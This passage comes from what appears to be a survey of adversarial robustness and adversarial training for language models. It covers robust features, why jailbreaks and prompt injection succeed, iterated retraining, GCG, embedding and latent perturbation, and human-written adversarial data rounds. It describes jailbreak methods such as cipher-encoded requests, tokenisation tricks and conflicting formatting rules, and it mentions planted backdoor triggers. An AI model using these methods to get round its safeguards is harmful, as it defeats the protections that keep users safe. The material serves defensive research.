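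- useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it tends to agree with the label;
- robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over every change δ that the attacker may make.

Negation in SNLI is a simple example. Let y be +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise, and let f be +1 if the hypothesis contains a negation and −1 if it doesn't. If the two agree in 80% of pairs, the average of y · f is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. But if an attacker can always add or remove a negation without changing the right answer, the worst-case average is −1. Ordinary training rewards a model for using this feature regardless of how easily an attacker can exploit it.

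To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to images so that an existing classifier mislabelled them, then relabelled the images to match its mistakes. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", with changes too faint for a person to notice. They trained a new classifier on these images alone, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The visible dogs could not have taught it to recognise cats, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about cats.

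In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that resisted attack. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a new classifier that was also fairly robust. If different models learn the same features, that would also explain why an attack made for one model often works on another.

Not every attack fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct attacks that don't use such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these attacks "adversarial bugs".

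The evidence is thinner for text. Swapping words for synonyms can mislead a classifier. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge film reviews, then used this attack to reduce its accuracy to 38%. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) found that synonym attacks on Yelp reviews carried over moderately well from one model to another. Shared fragile features would explain that, but so would similar training data.

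The mislabelled-image experiment is hard to repeat with text because a reader can see every replaced word, and the new word may be a legitimate clue to the label. The theory therefore probably applies to text in part, but nobody knows yet how many attacks on language models it explains. Negation in SNLI is a visible example.

### Gaps and conflicts in safety training

When a jailbreak succeeds, the chatbot has often interpreted the request correctly and answered it anyway. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons for this in *Jailbroken*.

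One proposed cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns many languages, codes and formats from its main training text, but its safety training covers far fewer situations. It may therefore understand a harmful request written in a cipher without having learned to refuse requests in that form. A weaker model that can't read the cipher is safe from this attack, so improving a model's abilities can make it vulnerable to new attacks.

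Jain and colleagues cite research in which attackers got a harmful request past safety filters by changing only how it was split into tokens. The wording was the same, and the model still understood it. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also describes a family of attacks that exploit weaknesses in particular models, such as uneven handling of different languages.

The other reason is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. For example, the attacker might add a harmless-looking rule about how to write the answer, which the model can't follow if it refuses. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute the success of many persuasion and role-play attacks to models' tendency to be helpful.

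Both explanations are easier to apply after a jailbreak has worked than before, because almost any success can be described as a gap in the training or a conflict between goals. A better test would be to train the model on safety examples in one unfamiliar format and see whether attacks in that format stop working while attacks in other formats still work.

### Instructions and data in one stream

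Prompt injection also works because the software around a chatbot joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any emails or web pages into one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but the same weights process all of them. A well-designed database program can send a command separately from the data a user typed, so the database never runs the data as a command. An ordinary language model has no such separation, so it has to learn from examples that "forward these messages" is an order when the user writes it and just part of the text when it appears in an email.

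Models can learn such distinctions fairly well. Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning reacted to oddly split questions as if they contained misspellings, and answered in garbled words. After instruction tuning, they answered normally. Experiments on a small Llama model suggested that the important step was training it on requests and replies marked as separate turns, which taught it to treat the two differently. However, learned behavior can fail on text unlike the training examples.

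The single stream explains why prompt injection is possible, but not why some models give way to it much less often than others.

### What more training examples can fix

Training can make a model less sensitive to typos, even though a fixed tokeniser still splits them the same way. Tao and colleagues trained language models further on noisy text and measured how much random character errors changed their next-token probabilities. With 10% of characters corrupted, the average change fell from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Dropping 10% of the words had about the same effect as the reduced figure. Training on character noise helped one of their text encoders less. It kept 59% of its clean score instead of 52%, while the encoder that reads single characters kept 70%.

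The kind of training example affects whether a model learns a shortcut more than the number of examples does. A million more inference pairs written in the same way would only strengthen the link between "nobody" and contradiction. To weaken that link, developers can add pairs in which "nobody" appears with other labels, or use a training method that gives less weight to pairs that a model can already solve when it sees only the hypothesis.

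Training on attacked inputs can also make a model rely less on fragile features. Dong and colleagues trained BERT on synonym swaps chosen to mislead it, which raised its accuracy on attacked reviews from 38% to 75%. This result covers only synonym swaps.

Safety examples can close a known gap, such as requests written in a particular cipher, but the next ability a model gains may open another. They can also teach the model to refuse more often when its goals conflict, but the conflict remains because a chatbot has to try to follow instructions to be useful.

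Training examples also can't separate instructions from data when both arrive in one stream. They can make a model ignore planted commands more reliably, but a firm barrier has to come from outside the model, such as software that blocks an agent from forwarding any email until the user approves.

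## How does iterated retraining work?

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs paired with the behaviour it should have shown. Iterated retraining does this in rounds, each using attacks on the latest version of the model. The repetition matters because fixing one weakness usually leaves others, and an attacker whose old method stops working will look for a new one.

### The loop

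Each round goes as follows:

1. Attack the current model, starting from inputs that it handles correctly.
2. Check that the change hasn't altered the right answer. If rewording turns an advertisement into a genuine invoice, a spam filter should let it through.
3. Add the inputs that made the model fail to a pool, each with its correct answer.
4. Train the model on a mixture of the pool and clean examples, which nobody has attacked.
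5. Return to step 1 with the retrained model.

Howe and colleagues ran a version of this loop on classifiers, including a spam filter. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, added them to the pool and trained on 1,000 examples. The first round used 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. They capped the attacked share at 80%, so from the fourth round on they used 800 attacked examples and 200 clean ones.

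They kept every attacked example, including those on which the attack had failed, but gave more weight to recent and high-loss examples. *ReSI* (2026), a version of the loop for chatbots, attacks the current model with several red-teaming methods and keeps only the attacks that drew an unsafe response.

The attack also has to get stronger as the model improves. Howe and colleagues raised the number of GCG search steps from 8 to 64 during training. At a fixed strength, the attack rarely succeeded against later versions of the model, so it would have supplied few useful examples.

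Skipping the check in step 2 can teach the model wrong answers. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks to prevent this. One asks whether two passwords match and tells the model to ignore anything after the second password, so tokens added there can't change the correct answer. For the other tasks, the researchers inspected a random sample of attacked examples by hand.

### The min-max objective

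The loop is an approximate way of solving a problem that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for image classifiers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its right answer, θ the model's weights, L the loss and E the average over the data. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner step finds the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss for each input. The outer step adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these highest losses. Ordinary training leaves out the inner step and lowers the loss on unchanged inputs. For an image, x + δ means slightly different pixel values, while for a text it might mean the same message with ten extra tokens.

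If the loss is low for every change in S, no allowed attack can succeed. That guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it depends on the search finding the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this on a few images by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each one. The searches all ended at similar losses, so they probably came close to the worst case. Searches over text are less reliable because the gradient only roughly predicts which token swap will raise the loss most.

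Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks against the current model for every small batch of training examples. A loop that attacks once per round takes less compute, but its examples become outdated during the round because each update to the weights changes which inputs the model handles worst.

### One-off augmentation and forgetting

One-off augmentation attacks the model once, or takes attacks from an existing collection, and never attacks the retrained model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats it separately from adversarial training.

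Suppose a spam filter blocks all 100 test advertisements when they are unaltered. Misspelling the product names gets 60 of them through, pasting in a paragraph of news gets 40 through, and using an invoice layout gets 20 through. Assume that the search always finds the easiest trick that still works, and that training on samples of a trick stops it completely but has no effect on the others. If the filter then goes through two rounds of training without samples of that trick, it becomes vulnerable to it again.

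The table shows the attack success rate at the start of each round, before that round's training.

| Round | One-off augmentation | Iterated, all samples kept | Iterated, only the newest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

One-off augmentation trains the filter only on misspellings. A developer who tested it again on the old misspelt samples would measure a success rate of 0%, although a new search would succeed 40% of the time. In later rounds, iterated retraining also finds the news paragraphs and the invoices. By round 4 the search finds nothing, but the filter could still have a fourth weakness that the search doesn't cover.

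If the developer discards old samples, misspellings get past the filter again in round 4. Training on them then lets the news paragraphs through again, and the attacks' success rate cycles through 60%, 40% and 20% indefinitely. Someone who looked only at the first three rounds would think the filter was steadily improving.

A developer who knew all three tricks in advance could put them in one training set and get the same result as the full loop for less money. The loop is useful when nobody knows the weaknesses beforehand.

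Real models can forget in this way. In *Defense without Forgetting* (2024), neural networks other than language models were trained against two or three attacks in turn and lost robustness to the earlier ones. *RvB* (2026) found no such loss over four rounds of attack and defence. Its later guardrails, the checks placed around an AI system, did better than the earlier ones against attacks from every round, but by the end they still stopped only 45% of new attacks. Guardrails may be less prone to forgetting than model weights because a developer can add a new rule without overwriting an old one.

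The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old attacks into each round's training data. *DACE* (2026) keeps an archive of attacks and counts how often each has succeeded (s) and failed (f) when replayed. It estimates the threat from an attack as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

An attack that succeeded in three of four replays scores 0.67, one that failed eight times out of eight scores 0.1, and one with no replays yet scores 0.5. Older results count for less, since an attack that failed against an old version of the model may work against a new one. The program adds some randomness to the scores before choosing the highest, so it occasionally rechecks attacks that seem harmless.

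*COPA* (2026) uses replay to defend models against prompt injection. It trains the model on one type of attack after another and keeps a limited store of samples from each. Before each new stage, it measures how reliably the model handles the stored samples, then replays mostly the ones it handles worst, while keeping a balance across attack types.

Keeping old examples doesn't help if training rarely uses them. Howe and colleagues ranked the examples in their pool by loss and by recency, averaged the two ranks, and halved an example's sampling weight for every 140 places it dropped in the combined ranking. Their smallest model trained for 60 rounds, so its pool grew to 12,000 examples. By the end, an example from the first round would usually have had almost no chance of selection, even if the model had begun to fail on it again.

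### Finding adversarial inputs

The method that produces the samples determines which weaknesses the loop can find. Human writers can invent tricks that no program searches for, but they are slow and expensive.

Word substitution can generate adversarial examples for classifiers automatically and with little compute. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, measured how much each word mattered by replacing it with an unknown word and recording how far the probability of the right label fell. Their program then tried synonyms for the most important word and kept the one that moved the model's internal representation of the text furthest towards the boundary between two labels. It continued with the next word until the label changed.

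In one film review, the program changed "tedious" to "wordy", and the classifier's probability for the correct label, negative, fell from 99% to 40%, although the review was still plainly negative. In a news item, the program changed "Ready to bet on alternative energy?" to "Prepare to depend on alternative energy?", which has a different meaning. The topic label still applied, but the same swap could change the correct answer in a task that depends on exact meaning.

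Gradient-guided token search, such as GCG, can find prompt endings that no person would write, but it needs the model's weights and a lot of computing power. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on one high-end processor to produce one sample for a model with 7 billion weights. The paper therefore introduced R2D2, a training method that reuses earlier searches.

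R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it picks eight, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model and trains the model on the results. When it picks a prompt again, the search continues from where it stopped. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Producing 4,000 samples from scratch would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours, while all of R2D2's training took 128.

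A language model can also write the attacks and revise them based on the target's answers. This produces readable text and doesn't require access to the target's weights. Some developers train the attacking model as well.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A classifier's training example needs only the right label. For a chatbot under a jailbreak, the training has to make a harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. *HarmBench* does this by adding three losses:

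−log(1 − p_harmful) − log(p_refusal) + L_useful

On the attacked prompt, p_harmful is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and p_refusal is the probability that it gives a fixed refusal. The first term, the "away" loss, is large when the harmful answer is likely. The second, the "toward" loss, is large when the refusal is unlikely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the harmful answer and 0.05 to the refusal. Using natural logarithms, the two terms add up to 5.3. If training lowers the probability of the harmful answer to 0.05 and raises that of the refusal to 0.9, the sum falls to 0.16.

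L_useful is the ordinary loss on good answers to harmless requests. Without it, a model could achieve a very low loss by refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues used log(p_harmful) as the away loss instead, because the original version balanced safety and usefulness less well. Their loss falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training could keep suppressing an answer the model would already almost never give. They added cut-offs to prevent this. They also tested a variant, CAPO, that compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model and needs no separate set of harmless requests.

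For many prompt injections, the target should be the user's completed task instead of a refusal.

### Perturbing embeddings

Searching over tokens is slow because an attack can only swap one token for another. Embeddings can change gradually, so continuous adversarial training shifts them directly instead of searching over tokens.

In Xhonneux and colleagues' method, the attack adds a small list of numbers, δ_i, to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. It repeats the following update ten times:

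δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of log p_harmful)

Each update moves every number by α in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. The attack keeps the length of every δ_i within a limit ε, set at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. The outer step then trains the model to refuse despite the shift.

The perturbed embeddings generally match no real tokens, so no attacker could type them. But the method can run a new attack for every training batch, as in Mądry and colleagues' original procedure. By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, R2D2's training required 299 times as much computation as this method. There is also no text to check in step 2 of the loop, so the method relies on the assumption that a shift smaller than ε leaves the meaning of the request unchanged.

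### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the hidden states passed between layers. They expected this to work better than perturbing embeddings because hidden states represent more abstract features. They usually perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and changed only the hidden states for the prompt, not those for the answer.

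Sheshadri and colleagues mainly used targeted attacks, which make a particular harmful answer more likely. Untargeted attacks instead use any perturbation that makes the desired answer less likely. Training with untargeted attacks gave similar protection against some jailbreaks but much less against others.

This approach can help when developers don't know which input causes a failure. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training data so that a secret phrase makes the model misbehave. A developer who doesn't know the phrase can't retrain the model on it. But if the developer knows roughly what the misbehaviour looks like, they can use the attack to search for hidden states that produce it, and then train the model to suppress the misbehaviour.

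Sheshadri and colleagues also compared two ways of keeping the model useful. One trains it on ordinary requests with good answers, and the other penalises it when its predictions on such requests differ from the original model's. The penalty generally worked better. They suspect it helps most when the example answers are worse than those the model could write itself.

### Combining text attacks with perturbations

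A small change to the embeddings of a harmful request may not reach a version that is worded quite differently. *MIXAT* (2025) therefore trains on perturbed rephrasings as well as perturbed originals. Before training, it rephrases each harmful request using a set of persuasion strategies. During training, it perturbs the embeddings of either the rephrased or the original requests in each batch, and a setting between 0 and 1 gives the probability that a batch uses rephrasings.

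The set of possible attacks is then

{ x′ + δ : x′ is a rephrasing of x, and the length of δ is at most ε }.

The rephrasing changes the wording a lot, and the perturbation searches the inputs close to the result. The researchers also tested a simpler combination, DualAT, which alternates between unperturbed rephrasings and perturbed plain requests. It protected one of their test models less well than rephrasing and perturbing the same input. Adding GCG samples to the rephrasings helped slightly, but training then took eight times as much compute.

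### Why would perturbed embeddings protect against real text?

Continuous training directly covers token swaps that move an embedding by less than ε. Most real attacks probably fall outside that range, because they add new tokens or rewrite the whole request, but continuous training still reduces the success of many such attacks.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation using a much simpler model. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each a list of numbers x_i with an answer y_i, followed by a new x. The answers follow a linear rule that changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to infer the rule and predict the missing answer. During training, an attack shifts the examples' embeddings by up to ε. At test time, a different attack shifts the last M examples by up to ρ before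 the model embeds them.

Fu and Wang prove that the model's average worst-case error under the test attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

The O notation omits constant factors. The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest. They measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The bound rises when the attacker can change more examples or change them further. It falls as ε grows, so training on larger embedding shifts lowers the limit on the damage from attacks on the input itself.

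The proof relies on several assumptions:

- the model has one layer and a linear form of attention;
- the numbers in the prompt come from a normal (bell-curve) distribution;
- training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself;
- training starts from weights of a particular form;
- embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs;
- the attacker changes only the end of the list of examples.

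The inputs in this model are also continuous, so the attacker can shift them slightly, which isn't possible with words. Fu and Wang argue that the two settings are similar because a real model also multiplies each token by an embedding matrix. But the theorem doesn't cover discrete changes from one token to another, which are the main difference between perturbed embeddings and real text.

The bound is also limited evidence that error falls as ε grows, because an upper limit can fall while the actual error stays the same. The O(1) term doesn't shrink however large ε becomes. The singular values come from the trained model, so they may change with ε too, and the bound is certain to fall only if they stay fixed.

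The theory predicts that robustness should improve when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, and researchers can test this on real models. Fu and Wang added a penalty for unequal singular values to continuous training and tried it on six chatbots. With the penalty, a judge model preferred Vicuna-7B's answers to an older model's 65% of the time, up from 37%, but attacks succeeded slightly more often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the preference rate fell from 46% to 30%, and robustness did not consistently improve.

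The adversarial loss also had a weight of 0.1 in the new method and 0.5 in the old one, which could by itself explain why Vicuna stayed more useful. In further tests on two of the models, changing the strength of the penalty fivefold had no consistent effect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that singular values explain why continuous training works.

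## Do more rounds help when people write the hard examples?

Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups paid people to write examples that fooled a model, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process. The writers usually found retrained models harder to fool, and over many rounds their examples became better training data than ordinary ones. Most of the gains, however, were on text similar to what the writers had produced. Some developers now train models to write the attacks, but the studies with people are still informative because several also collected ordinary data for comparison.

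### The first few rounds

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran three rounds of attacks on a filter for offensive messages. Online workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the filter would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point, and after every try they saw how the filter had classified the message. In the first round they averaged 4.56 points. The researchers then retrained the filter on 800 of the successful messages, and the average fell to 2.56. After a second retraining it fell to 1.6.

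The researchers next asked for offensive replies within a conversation instead of single messages, and the average rose again to 2.89. For example, "Reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult only if the other person has just said they love to read. Retraining on single messages had not prepared the filter for insults that depend on context.

Dinan and colleagues also collected the same number of offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a filter. The table compares the two retrained filters by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages a filter catches with the share of messages it flags that are offensive.

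| Training messages | Adversarial messages | Ordinary offensive messages | Original test comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Adversarial | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

Adversarial messages made the filter much better at catching other adversarial messages, but about four points worse on everything else.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the same approach for natural language inference and collected about 163,000 training examples over three rounds. Each writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. Other workers then checked the hypotheses that the model had misclassified. In the table, an apparent failure is a hypothesis for which the model's prediction differed from the writer's label, and a confirmed failure is one where the checkers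 agreed with the writer.

| Round | Model under attack | Apparent failures | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa | 17.5% | 8.6% |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | RoBERTa | 14.8% | 6.9% |

Much of the improvement after round 1 may come from the switch to RoBERTa, a stronger model. The drop from 8.1% to 6.9% better isolates the effect of another round, because both figures come from RoBERTa models and Wikipedia passages.

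Training on more rounds also raised accuracy on the combined test examples from all three rounds. BERT went from 19.8% with no adversarial data to 35.0%, 44.6% and 50.5% as the researchers added each round's data. It started below the 33% expected from guessing because the writers had chosen examples that fooled it or similar models. The extra data alone doesn't explain the gains, because RoBERTa's accuracy on the three rounds also rose by 15 to 28 points when the researchers swapped some of its ordinary training examples for the same number of adversarial ones. Its score on SNLI barely changed.

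It is less clear what the models learned. On the test examples from rounds 2 and 3, the fully trained RoBERTa scored 48.9% and 44.4%. A version given only the hypotheses, without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests were too hard for the models of the time. Another possibility is that RoBERTa's gains on these two rounds came largely from clues in the writers' wording, like those in SNLI.

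Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, reported a much larger improvement. They trained a detector of online hate over four rounds of about 10,000 entries each, and its accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for such detectors, rose from 60% to 95%. But they also changed the writers' instructions between rounds. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that turned a hateful text into an acceptable one, or the reverse. After the second round, they banned repetitive templates and told the writers to take inspiration from real hate sites. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement, so the study can't show how much came from the extra rounds.

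### Does the benefit carry over to other tests?

A fair comparison also has to rule out differences between the writers. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups, all writing questions about the same Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled a BERT model, another for each that fooled an ELECTRA model, and the third had no model to fool.

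The researchers ran only one round, but they separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. For each passage, they took the questions that had fooled BERT, an equal number drawn at random from everything the same group had written, and an equal number from the ordinary writers. They trained several models on each set of about 11,300 questions. The table shows the average percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the right one, on three adversarial test sets from earlier research and on 12 other question-answering datasets. None of the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa. For the last two columns, the training data also included the 23,100 questions BERT was originally trained on.

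| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Other tests | Adversarial tests, original data added | Other tests, original data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Random sample of attempts | 33.5 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Successful attempts only | 32.8 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 42.2 |

On the adversarial tests, training on either kind of adversarial data gave RoBERTa an advantage of eight or nine points. On the other tests, training on ordinary questions worked best. The main exception was DROP, a dataset whose creators also collected it adversarially. For BERT, on nine of the 12 datasets, training on ordinary questions was significantly better than training on adversarial ones.

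Keeping only the successful attempts gained nothing on the adversarial tests and lowered scores on the others by more than four points. One likely reason is that these questions were less varied. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the attempts and 50 of the successes. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so questions about them seldom fooled it and were mostly left out of the training data. Questions with a wrong reference answer are also more likely to count as successes, and the checkers examined only about a fifth of the questions.

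The results suggest that it is better to keep the failed attempts and mix them with ordinary data. Models trained on the random sample of attempts plus the original questions scored 8.3 points higher on the adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary questions, and only 0.7 points lower on the other tests.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one to three rounds were too few to judge the method. Running twenty rounds at the scale of *Adversarial NLI* would have been too slow and expensive, so they used only ten premises. These were passages from old books, on subjects such as Michael Faraday's childhood and experiments with yellow fever. Workers wrote hypotheses about a passage, and the model had to decide whether each one definitely followed from it.

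The researchers collected 550 hypotheses per round in each of three ways:

- **No model:** workers simply wrote hypotheses.
- **Fixed model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- **Updated model:** workers tried to fool a model that began as the same RoBERTa but that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far.

No worker took part in more than one of these groups. At least three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded hypotheses on which the checkers disagreed too much. This left 7,684 examples written without a model, 7,102 written against the fixed model and 6,911 written against the updated one. The updated-model set was the smallest, so any advantage it showed would not come from having more data.

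For the final test, the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same passages without any model in the loop, and dropped 21 whose labels turned out to be unclear. Test examples chosen to fool a model would have favoured training data collected the same way.

Ordinary data gave the best results after each of the first four rounds, which fits what Kaushik and colleagues found after one round. Its benefits then levelled off, while further rounds of adversarial data continued to improve results. By round 20, the model trained on updated-model data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% for ordinary data. The model trained on fixed-model data scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant. Individual workers scored 93.2%, so training on updated-model data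 closed a little over a third of the gap between ordinary training and human accuracy.

An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because workers took longer to write and check it. If the budget covers only 2,000 ordinary examples, about four rounds' worth, ordinary examples are clearly the better purchase. Wallace and colleagues judge that a larger budget is better spent on adversarial examples, even though it buys fewer of them.

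The researchers also trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same data. None of the writers had attacked it, so it could not benefit from examples aimed at its own weaknesses. It scored 69.1% before this training and improved as follows:

| Data from all 20 rounds | ALBERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 83.1% |
| Fixed model | 84.6% |
| Updated model | 85.8% |

The order is the same as for RoBERTa, but ALBERT made only 16% fewer errors with updated-model data than with ordinary data. Most of the improvement over the starting score came from having examples about these passages, regardless of type.

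Training on any of the three datasets left RoBERTa's scores about the same as before on tests with other premises. These tests were HANS, which checks whether a model wrongly treats a hypothesis as true because it repeats words from the premise, and a part of the MNLI dataset drawn from unfamiliar kinds of text. By round 20, each model had trained on roughly 700 hypotheses per passage, so the models may have learned a great deal about those ten passages and little about inference in general. Wallace and colleagues hope that the same process with many more passages would produce broader gains, but they didn't test this.

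### Harder, more varied or better aimed?

The advantage of adversarial data could come from examples that are harder, more varied, or aimed at what the current model still gets wrong. Wallace and colleagues cut their three datasets to the same size and measured several properties of each.

| Property | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
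| Reading level (school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Distinct pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

Writers who faced the fixed model produced longer and more complex hypotheses, with fewer giveaway clues, than those in the ordinary data. Their examples were no more varied, and the model they faced never changed, but the data still trained better models. Harder examples therefore seem to help even without greater variety or an updated target. However, in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, questions that had fooled BERT made worse training data than a random sample of attempts, even though they were harder for BERT. Difficulty therefore helps only if the examples still cover the whole task.

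Comparing the updated and fixed models shows the effect of writing against the current model. Writers fooled the fixed model at a fairly steady rate for all 20 rounds, so they could keep using the same tricks. The updated model became harder to fool, and the hypotheses written against it became more complex from round to round. Fewer giveaway clues can't explain the better results, because the last row of the table is almost the same for both datasets.

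This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of aiming examples at the updated model, since those examples were also longer and more varied. Retraining may help mainly by forcing writers to try something new, in which case aim and variety are parts of the same mechanism. ALBERT scored 1.2 points higher with updated-model data than with fixed-model data, and that gain can't come from examples aimed at ALBERT itself. RoBERTa's gain was larger, which suggests that some of it depended on attacking RoBERTa specifically. But 1.2 points is only about 12 of the 979 test questions, so ALBERT's gain could be partly chance.

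No comparison in these studies isolates the effect of variety. The updated-model data contained 10% more distinct word pairs than the ordinary data, but its sentences were 20% longer and would have contained more pairs anyway. The similarity scores are better evidence that the examples were more varied, though they don't show that variety caused the improvement. A direct test would be to train one model on a varied set of examples and another on a repetitive set, with both sets matched for length and difficulty and written to attack the same model.

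### When the hard examples have the wrong labels

Later rounds can also collect a larger share of bad data. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages are so ambiguous that their labels are little better than coin flips. A spam filter will disagree with about 10 of those labels however good it is. If it also makes 10 real mistakes, half of its apparent mistakes are due to bad labels. If retraining then cuts the real mistakes to 2, bad labels account for 10 of the remaining 12.

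The figures from *Adversarial NLI* fit this pattern. Checkers confirmed 62% of the model's apparent failures in the first round, but only about 49% in each of the next two. The hate-speech writers' entries also became harder to judge. Agreement between Vidgen and colleagues' checkers, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third, partly because more of the entries expressed hatred indirectly. Without careful checking, later rounds will train the model on more of the writers' mistakes.

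Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed this problem mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their idealised version of the loop, attackers find all the current model's errors in every round. The next training set combines the original data with the errors from all earlier rounds, and each new model gets at most a fraction ε of this mixture wrong. If more than a fraction ε of inputs have random labels, those inputs soon make up a substantial part of the mixture.

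Progress can stall even when every label is correct. Shirali and colleagues combine the models from all rounds by majority vote. After three rounds, the error of the vote is at most on the order of ε², provided the original data are similar enough to the inputs that matter. But for any number of rounds, there are cases where the error is still at least ε²/8. If ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25% and ε²/8 is about 0.03%.

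The reason is a form of forgetting. In an equal mixture of the original data and 19 sets of past errors, each set makes up 5%. A model allowed to get 5% wrong could fail on one entire set and still meet its target, so replaying old examples doesn't guarantee that the model will keep handling all of them.

The theorem is consistent with the 20-round experiment because it describes the worst case and concerns error rates far below a single model's. The best RoBERTa model of Wallace and colleagues still got 15.6% of the test questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the loop on SNLI and on a set of images, and the error levelled off above zero although a perfect score was possible. They gave more weight to existing examples that the models had got wrong, but nobody wrote new ones, so the simulations don't show how far inventive attackers could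 push a model.

### How much longer does an attack take?

For a safety filter, the effort needed to find a failure may matter more than average accuracy. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this effort in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). In their system, one model continued a story by a sentence, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which someone was injured. An attack succeeded if the classifier accepted a continuation that included an injury.

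They retrained the classifier in three rounds, each with a different source of examples. In the first, contractors wrote attacks by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. The adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones, so the training set stayed at about 166,000 examples.

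Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed for each successful attack, from 20 to 44 minutes by hand and from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool. The 44-minute estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. A contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37. This improvement offers little protection if a single failure can cause harm.

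Retraining didn't measurably change performance on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious continuations, and the share of harmless continuations wrongly rejected went from 25.5% to 24.5%. With only two initial misses, the test was too small to detect even a halving of the failure rate.

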